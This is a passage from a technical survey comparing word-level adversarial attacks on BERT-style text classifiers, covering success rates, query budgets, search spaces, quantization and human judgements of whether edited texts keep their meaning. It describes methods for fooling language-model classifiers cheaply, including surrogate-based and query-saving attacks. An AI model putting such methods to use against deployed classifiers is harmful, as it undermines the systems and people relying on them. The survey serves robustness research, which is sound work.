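PSO's success rate is more than twice the 39.50% reported in the VDBA paper, and BAE's is nearly twice the 32.25% reported there. PSO's lead over BAE has grown from 7 points to 32. A full swarm has time to combine replacements, whereas BAE's greedy search gains less from extra queries once it has tried every word on its list. PSO also had a higher similarity than BAE despite changing more words, which again suggests that HowNet's replacements stay closer to the original than BERT's.

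Ni and colleagues measured success rates of 99.00% for PSO and 85.34% for BAE against a smaller network they call TextCNN. PSO changed 18.0% of the words and BAE changed 9.8%. Nearly every attack does well against this classifier, so the attacks differ more clearly in how many words they change than in how often they succeed.

As in Wang and colleagues' papers, the new method ranked first. Against DistilBERT, it led CLARE, an older attack that also inserts words, by only 0.09 points, although CLARE's similarity was lower (0.820). Ni's doctoral thesis, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), devotes a chapter to the same attack, but Ni was also the paper's first author, so the thesis does not count as a second independent test.

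Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) provide an independent comparison in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, as they had no new attack to promote. They tested whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save space, makes a classifier harder to fool. They ran three attacks from the TextAttack library on 1,000 test texts. The table gives accuracy on Emotion, with success rates calculated from it in brackets.

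| Classifier | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 92.60% | 2.00% (97.8%) | 6.90% (92.5%) | 7.78% (91.6%) |
| DistilBERT | 92.70% | 1.51% (98.4%) | 5.40% (94.2%) | 5.66% (93.9%) |

In separate experiments, the two groups got similar success rates against DistilBERT, with 94.8% and 93.9% for PSO and 91.8% and 94.2% for PWWS. Neshaei and colleagues attacked a model with the same name, "distilbert-base-uncased-emotion", as the one the CEMA paper links to. If it is the same classifier, a more robust model cannot explain PSO's 39.5% in the VDBA and CEMA papers. The small query budget is the most likely reason, though the studies also differ in their similarity rules and perhaps in their code.

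PWWS and TextFooler, two greedy attacks, did at least as well as particle swarm search in Neshaei and colleagues' tests. The swarm's lead over BAE in the capped tables therefore does not show that it beats greedy search in general. Neither group tested HotFlip, TextBugger or DeepWordBug on Emotion, and neither used SST-5, so the gradient and character results still come only from Wang and colleagues' tables.

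### Fragile successes

Neshaei and colleagues also tested quantized copies of the classifiers on the edited texts. The quantized DistilBERT correctly classified 27.30% of the PWWS texts, 15.71% of the TextFooler texts and 9.74% of the PSO texts, compared with 5.40%, 1.51% and 5.66% for the original. In one example, TextFooler-style replacements turned "i do feel insecure sometimes" into "i do flavour unsafe sometimes". The original DistilBERT's label changed from fear to sadness, while the quantized copy's label remained fear.

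They conclude that quantization makes classifiers more robust. Their test supports a narrower claim, because the attacks searched for edits using only the original models and never queried the quantized ones. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which can leave a text just past the decision boundary. A slight change to the model's numbers may then flip the label back. An attacker with access to the quantized model could continue the search.

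PSO's texts lost the least effectiveness after the change, both here and with BERT, where accuracy rose only from 7.78% to 13.53%. This is some evidence in PSO's favour that a plain success rate would not show.

Adversarial training helped less in the same study. When Neshaei and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler examples made from a tenth of Emotion's training data, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.00% to 5.25%. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect against VDBA. Adding examples from BAE, FD, HotFlip, PSO and TextBugger to the training data cut VDBA's success rate against BERT from 46.20% to 23.85% on Emotion and from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST-5. VDBA draws its edits from the same five attacks, so the classifier had already trained on the kinds of edit it faced.

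### Time per example on Emotion

The running times in Ni and colleagues' table differ by a factor of about 1,000. PWWS took 0.7 seconds per message, since it only has to look up synonyms in WordNet and query the victim. BAE took 21.7 seconds, PSO 73.8 and BERT-Attack 707.9. BERT-Attack's time may come largely from scoring combinations of word pieces, since queries alone can't account for it.

Neshaei and colleagues took an average of one hour to generate a set of examples with TextFooler and four hours with PSO, on Google Colab. If each set had 1,000 texts, that is 3.6 and 14.4 seconds per text, which would make PSO about five times faster than in Ni and colleagues' test. The hardware differed, though, and Neshaei and colleagues' averages also cover film reviews, so the ratios within each study are more useful than the seconds. PSO took 3.4 times as long as BAE in Ni and colleagues' study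 and four times as long as TextFooler in the Colab study.

The query columns leave out the extra computation that surrogate attacks require. Wang and colleagues list 100 queries for CEMA in their table, but they also trained six surrogate models, at about four minutes each on one graphics card, and then ran three older attacks on every text.

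## How much depends on candidates, search and query budget

When one attack beats another, the reason may be the candidates it tries, the way it searches through them, or the number of queries it can make. Published attacks often differ in all three. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) takes candidates from both BERT and word vectors and searches them with a beam of width 10. It succeeded on 97.9% of MR film-review sentences against a BERT classifier, while BAE, which takes candidates from BERT alone and searches greedily, succeeded on 90.6%. But BeamAttack averaged 650 queries on MR and BAE 104, so this comparison can't show which difference produced the extra seven points.

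Differences in filters also make searches harder to compare. An attack's search space is the set of edited texts that its candidates and filters allow, and a looser filter makes any search look better. Yoo and colleagues point out that the TextFooler paper compared its search with the genetic attack's even though TextFooler filtered texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack used a language model.

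### Three candidate sources, three search methods

Zang and colleagues separated the effects of candidates and search by running each of three search methods on each of three candidate sources. The table shows percentage success rates against BERT on SST-2, the two-class film-review dataset. The greedy search comes from PWWS.

| Candidates | Greedy | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counter-fitted vectors and a language model | 56.2 | 66.2 | 74.4 |
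| WordNet | 64.6 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| HowNet | 74.8 | 74.4 | 91.2 |

Taking candidates from HowNet instead of WordNet adds 10.3 points when the search method is particle swarm. Replacing greedy search with the swarm adds 16.4 points when the candidates come from HowNet. About two-fifths of the full attack's 26.6-point lead over PWWS therefore comes from the candidates and three-fifths from the search.

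How much the candidate words and the search method each contribute depends on the victim model and the text. Against the BiLSTM on SST-2, using HowNet candidates raises the particle swarm's success rate by 14.6 points, while replacing greedy search with the swarm adds only 6.1 points when both use HowNet. Against BERT on long IMDB reviews, the swarm contributes more, adding 18.2 points compared with 2.5 from HowNet. Averaged over both victim models and all three datasets, each change adds roughly ten points.

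The grid lists the same six results for the genetic search with HowNet as for the swarm search with counter-fitted vectors, probably because someone copied the wrong row. The genetic search's HowNet results are therefore unreliable.

The grid also sets no limit on queries, which favours the swarm, and it tests each candidate source at only one level of strictness. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the counter-fitted candidates without changing the search, the genetic attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. That gain is larger than the gain from replacing greedy search with a swarm, but the looser limits also let through more edits that changed the sentiment.

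### Many searches in the same space

Yoo and colleagues changed only the search and kept the candidates and filters constant. The next table shows some of their results for BERT on MR, with the success rate first and the mean number of queries per successful attack in brackets. "Full greedy" tests every candidate for every word, keeps the best single change and repeats. The ranking methods first set the order in which to try changing the words.

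| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Ranking by gradient | 19.8% (14) | 53.4% (24) | 56.6% (46) |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0% (41) | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |
| Full greedy | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) | 80.0% (1,670) |
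| Swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

Particle swarm search's success rate ranges from 21.8% to 82.4% depending on the search space. Switching to a different search method changes the success rate by at most 29 points, and by fewer than five with counter-fitted vectors. Yoo and colleagues required each counter-fitted replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, a much stricter rule than TextFooler's. So few candidates pass that even the best search method can find few successful attacks.

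Particle swarm search and beam search had the highest success rates overall. Across all victim models and datasets, particle swarm search had a success rate 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search but used 6.3 times as many queries, or 10.8 times as many with one extreme case included. Genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one.

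Yoo and colleagues also measured success under different query budgets. On MR and Yelp, the ranking methods succeeded most often when queries were scarce, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The two population methods did worse. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short, and either beam search or particle swarm search when time and queries aren't limited.

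### The same search in different spaces

Maheshwary and colleagues tested a new search method against four older attacks, each time in the older attack's own search space. Their method saves queries when it ranks words. A separate attention model, trained on a different dataset, first weighs all the words without querying the victim model. For each word, the attack then groups candidate versions with similar sentence vectors and queries only one version from each group. The word's score is its attention weight multiplied by the largest drop in probability.

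On IMDB with BERT, Maheshwary and colleagues' method cut PWWS's mean number of queries from 1,584 to 563 and lowered its success rate from 97.5% to 96.4%. In TextFooler's search space, queries fell from 1,130 to 750 and the success rate from 98.8% to 98.4%. Across all their tests, the method reduced queries by 75% and the success rate by less than two percentage points.

These comparisons also show how much the search space matters, because the new search was the same in each. It succeeded on 71.1% of the IMDB reviews in the genetic attack's space and 98.4% in TextFooler's. Both spaces take candidates from counter-fitted vectors, so most of the 27-point difference must come from the filters and the length of the candidate lists.

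Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, argue that the search space has a much greater effect than the search method. They ran eight attacks against BERT in their original spaces and in two shared ones. The strict space takes 20 candidates from HowNet, protects stopwords and requires a high similarity under BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors. The loose space takes 20 candidates from RoBERTa and has no filters. The table gives success rates on MR, in per cent.

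| Attack | Strict space | Original space | Loose space |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 29.8 | 61.3 | 96.6 |
| TextBugger | 27.6 | 58.7 | 98.4 |
| TextFooler | 28.7 | 71.8 | 96.4 |
| PWWS | 42.1 | 80.2 | 98.8 |
| Genetic attack | 32.6 | 52.4 | 74.9 |
| Faster genetic attack | 51.9 | 43.1 | 92.6 |
| Swarm | 47.5 | 90.1 | 100.0 |

BAE, TextBugger and TextFooler all rank words by importance and replace them greedily. Their success rates differ by up to 13 points in their original search spaces, but by at most about two points in either shared space. On AG News, BAE succeeded on 17.9% of texts and TextBugger on 54.4% in their original spaces, compared with 9.7% and 10.8% in the strict shared space. Most of the difference between the three attacks therefore comes from their candidates and filters.

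The choice of search space can reverse a ranking. The faster genetic attack is nine points behind the older genetic attack in the original spaces but 18 points ahead in the loose space.

The choice of search still matters. In the strict space, the swarm beat the three simple greedy attacks by at least 17 points, even though Zhan and colleagues had cut it to 10 particles and 10 iterations. It used 851 queries per successful attack, compared with BAE's 112. In the loose space, it beat BAE by only three points and used 17 times as many queries. A better search seems to help most when successful edits exist but are hard to find, and to help little when almost any edit works or the filters leave almost no edits to try.

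Longer candidate lists also require more queries. When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of candidates per word from 10 to 50 on AG News, success rose by 19% and queries by 121%.

### From a sentence to a full review

The number of queries depends on the length of the text and grows at a different rate for each search method. Suppose each word has 10 usable candidates, and an attack must change 3 words in a 20-word sentence or 12 in a 200-word review. These numbers of changes roughly follow the shares of words that TextFooler changed on MR and IMDB. Let W be the number of words in the text, K the number of candidates per word and m the number of words changed. The swarm has N = 60 particles, and the gradient attack uses a beam of width β = 10.

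| Search | Cost | 20 words | 200 words | Growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ranking, then replacement | 1 + W + mK queries | 51 | 321 | 6 times |
| Full greedy | mWK queries | 600 | 24,000 | 40 times |
| Swarm, one generation | NWK queries | 12,000 | 120,000 | 10 times |
| Gradient flips | βm forward and backward passes | 30 | 120 | 4 times |

Ranking words by deletion takes a number of queries proportional to the text's length, because it deletes each word once. Full greedy search tests every word again for each change, so its query count grows with the square of the length if the number of changes also grows in proportion to length. For gradient flips, the number of passes depends only on how many flips the attack needs, though each pass takes longer on a longer text.

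The figures for particle swarm search are upper limits for a version that, like TextAttack's, tests every candidate before each mutation. A version that mutates at random needs only 60 queries per generation regardless of text length, or about 1,260 for the initial population and 20 generations. Query counts above 80,000 on IMDB must therefore come from implementations that test the candidates.

Yoo and colleagues' measurements for BERT with HowNet candidates show similar growth. From MR to Yelp, whose reviews average about 150 words, the query count for ranking by deletion rose about sixfold, from 59 to 364. The count rose 17-fold for full greedy search and 31-fold for both beam search and particle swarm search. Ranking by gradient rose only fourfold, from 46 to 189, but it uses gradients only to order the words and still queries the victim model on each replacement. Most of the measured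 counts are well below the calculated ones because filters remove candidates and many attacks succeed early.

### Older attacks with 100 queries

A fixed query limit therefore weakens attacks far more on long texts. The table shows success rates against BERT, in per cent, from *SEP-Attack* (2026) for several older attacks limited to 100 queries per text. The last column is the paper's own attack, which submits only ten edited texts to BERT.

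| Texts | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | SEP-Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MR | 47.1 | 37.8 | 45.9 | 70.2 |
| AG News | 18.8 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 58.8 |
| Yelp | 14.8 | 27.7 | – | 93.0 |
| IMDB | 7.1 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 99.1 |

The table omits TextBugger's Yelp result because its three published Yelp figures, one for each victim model, are the same as its MR figures in a different order.

In Jin and colleagues' tests without a query limit, TextFooler had success rates of about 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. With a limit of 100 queries, the rates fell to 47% and 7%. The classifiers differed between the two settings, but the limit alone could explain most of the fall on IMDB. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so the attack runs out of queries before it has ranked every word.

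The query limit also changes which attack performs best. TextFooler beats DeepWordBug on the short MR sentences but loses to it on the other three datasets. The same holds against the other two victim models, an LSTM and a convolutional network. On a 90-word text, each attack has nine queries left after ranking the words. TextFooler may not finish testing the candidates for its first word, while DeepWordBug as published can misspell several words without further queries.

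SEP-Attack avoids the problem by searching on four surrogate models. It first replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words where the replacements are least useful, and submits the ten texts that seem most likely to transfer. These ten queries don't include calls to the surrogates, so the table compares queries to the victim model, not total computation.

### Choosing words with fewer queries

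Other recent attacks keep the greedy approach but try to avoid deleting every word in turn. Hybrid Select, described in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025), splits the text into N parts, removes each in turn, and further splits the part whose removal most lowers the correct label's probability. Once a part is shorter than a tenth of the text, it deletes single words instead. A variant makes the first split at sentence boundaries.

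With N = 3, Hybrid Select narrows a 200-word review to about 67, 23 and then 8 words, using three queries in each round. It then deletes each of the eight remaining words in turn, with one query per deletion. Including one query for the original review, it finds the first word to attack in 18 queries, compared with 201 for a full ranking.

The overall savings are much smaller. The table shows mean queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, with WordNet synonyms throughout and N = 3.

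| Texts | Mean words | Deletion | Hybrid | Sentence-level Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 50 | 38 | 38 |
| AG News | 43 | 153 | 138 | 164 |
| Yelp | 157 | 329 | 346 | 319 |
| IMDB | 215 | 425 | 392 | 362 |

Success rates stayed within about one point. One likely reason for the modest reduction in queries is that deletion ranks all the words at once, while Hybrid Select has to search again for each further word. Both methods also still have to test the synonyms. Belde and colleagues give an example on IMDB with about 25% fewer queries, 362 instead of 484, but the comparison is with an older splitting method. The reduction is 15% compared with ordinary deletion.

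Dynamic Select instead learns from a validation set how many parts to use for texts of different lengths. On IMDB, it needed 456 queries on its own, more than deletion did, and 395 when combined with Hybrid Select.

In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) do most of the work before the real attack. They first attack reviews that contain any of 200 frequent words, record which substitutions flip the label, and score each substitution by its effect, how often it works and how much it changes the meaning. In the real attack, they apply the highest-scoring substitutions first, then undo any that weren't needed.

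| Attack on BERT, IMDB | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| BAE | 55.3% | 805 |
| TextBugger | 91.9% | 735 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 |
| Swarm with HowNet | 100.0% | 104,624 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 39 |
| Enhos and colleagues | 99.7% | 27 |

E2A, the closest competitor, also learns in advance which words matter, but it does not rank their replacements. TextFooler's 107 queries are hard to explain, since deleting each word of an average IMDB review in turn would take twice as many. The run may have used shorter texts or a ranking method that needs fewer queries.

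The 27 queries do not include the preparation, which Enhos and colleagues put at about 100,000 attacks. Even at one query per attack, spreading these over the 1,000 test reviews would add 100 queries to each. An attacker can avoid querying the victim model during preparation by building the dictionary on a similar model, and the attack then still succeeds on 99.3% of reviews with 30 queries. The dictionary covers only two-class sentiment, so SST-5 or Emotion would need separate scores for the different label changes.

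### Chaining attacks

Attacks with different searches often fail on different texts, so an attacker can run several in turn. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) build chains of three attacks, drawn from seven that use only the victim's final label. Each attack starts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared query budget. The chain stops when an edited text flips the label and meets the limits on similarity and changed words.

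The best attack to combine with a strong one may be a weak one that flips different texts. Suppose attack A flips 60 of 100 texts. Attack B flips 55, including 50 that A also flips, while attack C flips only 30, including 10 that A also flips. With enough queries for both attacks in each pair, A and B together flip 65 texts, but A and C flip 80. Order also matters, because a first attack that uses many queries leaves fewer for the others.

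Seven attacks allow 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three. Chen and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to find chains that combine a high success rate with few changed words. They search once, using 100 MR sentences and BERT, and reuse the chosen chain on other datasets and victim models. They report that it consistently beat strong single attacks and hand-built chains.

### Which rankings hold up

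When both methods have the same candidates and plenty of queries, particle swarm search still beats simple importance ranking, but its advantage over beam search mostly disappears. When queries are scarce, it does worse than importance ranking. On Yelp with HowNet candidates, it also changed more of the words than beam search did, 6.1% compared with 2.4%.

HowNet's lead over other sources of candidate words depends on the filters. HowNet easily beat counter-fitted vectors under Yoo and colleagues' strict rule for word similarity. But Zhan and colleagues, who compared the sources before adding any similarity filter, found counter-fitted vectors and masked language models more effective than HowNet or WordNet. Similarly, how BAE ranks against TextFooler is weak evidence about whether BERT is a better source of words, unless both attacks use the same filters.

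There is less evidence on gradient flips and character edits. The number of queries gradient flips need grows slowly because of how the method works, but none of these studies ran HotFlip's flips in the same search space as the other attacks. The controlled grids include only whole-word replacements, so they can't separate the effect of character edits from that of the search. For single sentences like those in SST-5, Yoo and colleagues' results favour beam search, which HotFlip already uses, but they tested it only on tasks with two or three classes.

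## Whether the edited text keeps its meaning

Looser filters raise the success rate of almost any attack, but some of the extra successes may be texts whose correct label has changed. If an edit turns "good" into "bad" and the classifier changes its label to match, the classifier is right, but the edit is still counted as a successful attack when success is measured automatically.

A fairer figure would be

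valid success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their original label

and only human readers can supply the last factor. Zang and colleagues collected it for SST-2, the two-class film reviews. They sampled 200 edited sentences, had three crowd workers mark each as positive or negative, and took the majority vote. The table gives percentages, with the last column calculated from the other two. "Looser genetic" is the genetic attack with weaker limits on its candidates.

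| Victim | Attack | Success | Label kept | Valid success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | Sememe+PSO | 91.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 |
| BERT | PWWS | 64.6 | 66.5 | 43.0 |
| BERT | Genetic | 66.2 | 74.5 | 49.3 |
| BERT | Looser genetic | 83.5 | 56.5 | 47.2 |
| BiLSTM | Sememe+PSO | 93.8 | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 73.3 | 72.0 | 52.8 |
| BiLSTM | Genetic | 67.7 | 65.5 | 44.3 |
| BiLSTM | Looser genetic | 90.3 | 59.5 | 53.7 |

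The looser limits raised the genetic attack's success rate against BERT by 17 points but did not raise its valid success rate. Against the BiLSTM, they raised the success rate by 23 points and the valid success rate by nine. The swarm still leads when only valid successes are counted, so reversed reviews do not explain its lead. The workers gave unedited sentences their dataset label 90.0% of the time, so some of the disagreement is ordinary noise. The three standard attacks did not differ significantly in how often workers gave the edited sentences their original label, but for all three the rate was significantly lower than for unedited sentences.

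### What a similarity score measures

Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and an attack that ranks words by importance edits those words first. Ordinary word vectors are a poor safeguard against changes in meaning because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts.

Suppose a toy encoder adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and only the third coordinate records sentiment. In this invented example, "The food was" contributes (4, 5, 0).

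| Last word | Word vector | Sentence vector | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---:|
| good | (3, 2, 1) | (7, 7, 1) | 1.00 |
| bad | (3, 2, −1) | (7, 7, −1) | 0.98 |
| godo | (1, 4, 1) | (5, 9, 1) | 0.96 |

The two opposites have a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the three words their sentences share make the sentences even more similar. A filter with a minimum of 0.97 would accept the reversed review and reject the typing error.

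The cosine measures the angle between two sentence vectors but not the direction of the change. A misspelling moves the vector because of how the encoder splits words, whereas a new word moves it because the content is different. A score of 0.95 for a misspelling therefore partly reflects how the encoder handles spelling, while the same score for a new word could come from a harmless synonym or from a word that reverses the sentiment. Before using one threshold for both, researchers would have to measure how often readers still assign the original label at that score for each kind of edit.

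Real encoders have the same weakness. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the attacked words with a single type of substitute, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. They compared the texts using the sentence encoder USE over a 15-word window. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even with random frequent words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. A stronger, newer encoder did no better, but two small models trained to rate sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better on average.

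Counter-fitted word vectors, which push antonyms apart, distinguish antonyms from synonyms well. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates true synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.980 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". The last score is below 0.5 because those forms are often closer to the original word than a synonym is.

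### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also sorted the replacement words in finished attacks by their relation to the original words. A program chose the sense in which each original word was used, and they looked up the replacement in WordNet. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the right sense, while "urge" is a synonym only in another sense. The table gives each type as a percentage of all replaced words in attacks on a BERT news classifier. TF-adj is the stricter version of TextFooler.

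| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PWWS | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 89.4 |
| TF-adj | 4.3 | 9.6 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

(The paper's main text gives 20.2% for PWWS in the first column.) TextFooler's results on SST-2 are much the same, with 0.9% true synonyms and 90.1% in the last column.

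"Synonym substitution" is a misleading name given these figures, but it doesn't follow that nine in ten of TextFooler's edits are invalid, because WordNet lists few synonyms for many words, the program can pick the wrong sense, and nobody rated the words in the last column. One of those words, "Malaysia", replaced "Singapore" in a story about arthritis drugs, which makes the report false but hardly changes its topic.

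The near absence of antonyms also does not show that the edits preserve sentiment. A search against a topic classifier gains little by choosing opposites, and a word can reverse the sentiment of a text without being a dictionary antonym. In one TextFooler attack on a film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". WordNet would not list "baffling" as the opposite of "riveting", but few readers would still call the review positive.

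### Whether readers keep the label

Garg and Ramakrishnan, who created BAE, mixed 100 original texts from each of three datasets with successful adversarial versions of those texts, and three annotators judged the sentiment. The annotators gave the expected label to 90.3–95.7% of the originals, 84.3–85.2% of the texts from BAE's replacement mode, and 79.1–83.1% of TextFooler's. They also rated how natural each text was, from 1 to 5. On two of the datasets, the originals scored 4.26 and 4.35, BAE's replacements 3.91 and 3.89, and TextFooler's texts 3.17 and 3.41.

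In the largest independent study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reached a very different result for BAE. They surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, drawn from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. They used TextAttack to run nine word-based attacks against DistilBERT classifiers. Each participant read five edited texts and five unrelated originals one at a time, labelled the sentiment of each, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants compared edited texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the edits kept the meaning.

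| Attack | Label kept | Thought to be altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

BAE's texts were among the least suspicious but also among the least faithful to the originals, as expected from a language model that fills blanks with any word that fits the context. TextFooler's texts were clumsier, but they kept their sentiment almost as often as unedited texts did.

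The share of BAE's edited texts that keep their original label fell from about 85% to 55%, probably because Garg and Ramakrishnan filtered out antonyms in sentiment tasks and TextAttack's version does not. Most later comparisons use a library version, so the lower figure may describe them better.

Because readers chose between only two classes, their 55.4% accuracy on BAE's edited reviews can also be explained in two ways. If every edit either preserved or reversed the sentiment, and readers erred as often as on the unedited texts, BAE reversed about 43% of the reviews. If the edits instead left some reviews with no clear sentiment, so that readers had to guess, this happened to about 86% of the reviews. A "neither" option would have distinguished the two cases.

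The samples also differed. Dyrmishi and colleagues drew texts as evenly as they could from each level of editing, up to 40% of the words, while Zang and colleagues had discarded anything above 25%. The swarm's texts kept their label less often here, 63.5% of the time compared with 70.5% and 72.0%, which may partly reflect its heavier edits in TextAttack. However, one badly chosen word can change a text's label, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation across the nine attacks between the share of words changed and how often texts kept their label.

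### Judging one substitution at a time

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used a much harder test, in which crowd workers saw single substitutions with a few words of context. There were 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on news texts and Yelp reviews. The workers rated their agreement that each change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. For TextFooler, 24% of substitutions scored 5 ("somewhat agree") or higher, compared with 3% for BAE.

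They called an attack valid only if every one of its substitutions was, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) = p(1)v + p(2)v² + p(3)v³ + …

where v is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of attacks that make i of them. With v at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has 5.8%, and one that changes three has 1.4%. The totals came to around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, hence the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

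The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, since readers become less forgiving as changes add up. But good substitutions may cluster in the same texts, which would raise the true share. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts had only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

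The 4% is also compatible with the 86% of TextFooler texts that kept their label in the larger survey, because the studies measured different things. Replacing "pie" with "ham" in a film review changes the meaning of the sentence but not its sentiment. An attack on a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the sentiment, so the 4% is too harsh a measure of whether the classifier made a mistake, though it is a fair test of the claim that the edited text keeps its meaning.

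### Thresholds set by human judgement

Many researchers who designed attacks claimed that their edits preserve a text's meaning. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that people still classified the texts edited by their genetic attack correctly and found them similar to the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues wrote that researchers in such studies often ask people how similar two texts are, and that people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words.

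Morris and colleagues asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

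They then looked for the similarity scores at which people did agree that the meaning was preserved. Judges rated word pairs and passage pairs at different levels of similarity, and their ratings suggested minimum cosine similarities of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between passages. TextFooler's minimum for words was 0.5. TF-adj is TextFooler with the new thresholds and a grammar checker. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

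| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adj | Success, TextFooler | Success, TF-adj |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. Removing that threshold raised TF-adj's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. With all of TF-adj's constraints in place, switching from greedy to genetic search raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0% and took over 160 times as many queries.

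These low rates do not measure how many valid attacks exist. Hauser and colleagues object that a threshold set where people agree on average rejects every acceptable substitution below it, and their own ratings included some. The rate also depends on what counts as valid. If readers only have to give the edited text the original label, as they do for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, then roughly three-quarters of MR sentences have a valid attack. TF-adj found one for about a tenth of sentences under the stricter standard that readers agree the meaning is unchanged.

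TF-adj often replaces a word with another form of the same word, because these forms pass its strict similarity threshold more easily than synonyms do. They made up 43% of its replacements on news texts. Many break the grammar, and the grammar checker misses them. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors.

Yet such edits can give the clearest evidence against a classifier. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a reviewer advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's label from negative to positive, although the plural doesn't make the review favourable.

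### What readers notice

An edited text can keep its meaning and still look altered to readers. Morris and colleagues showed judges an even mix of original MR sentences and TextFooler's versions. The judges marked 57% of the edited sentences and 19% of the originals as computer-altered. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the shares were 60% and 21%. Participants who suspected a text identified 45% of its changed words, and when told how many words had changed, participants identified 52%.

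Participants suspected 86.8% of the edited texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. They also became more suspicious as the share of changed words grew, which may explain why the swarm's texts did worst in this survey. Zang and colleagues, with their 25% limit, found no significant difference in naturalness between the swarm's sentences (2.18 to 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 3) and the originals (2.30).

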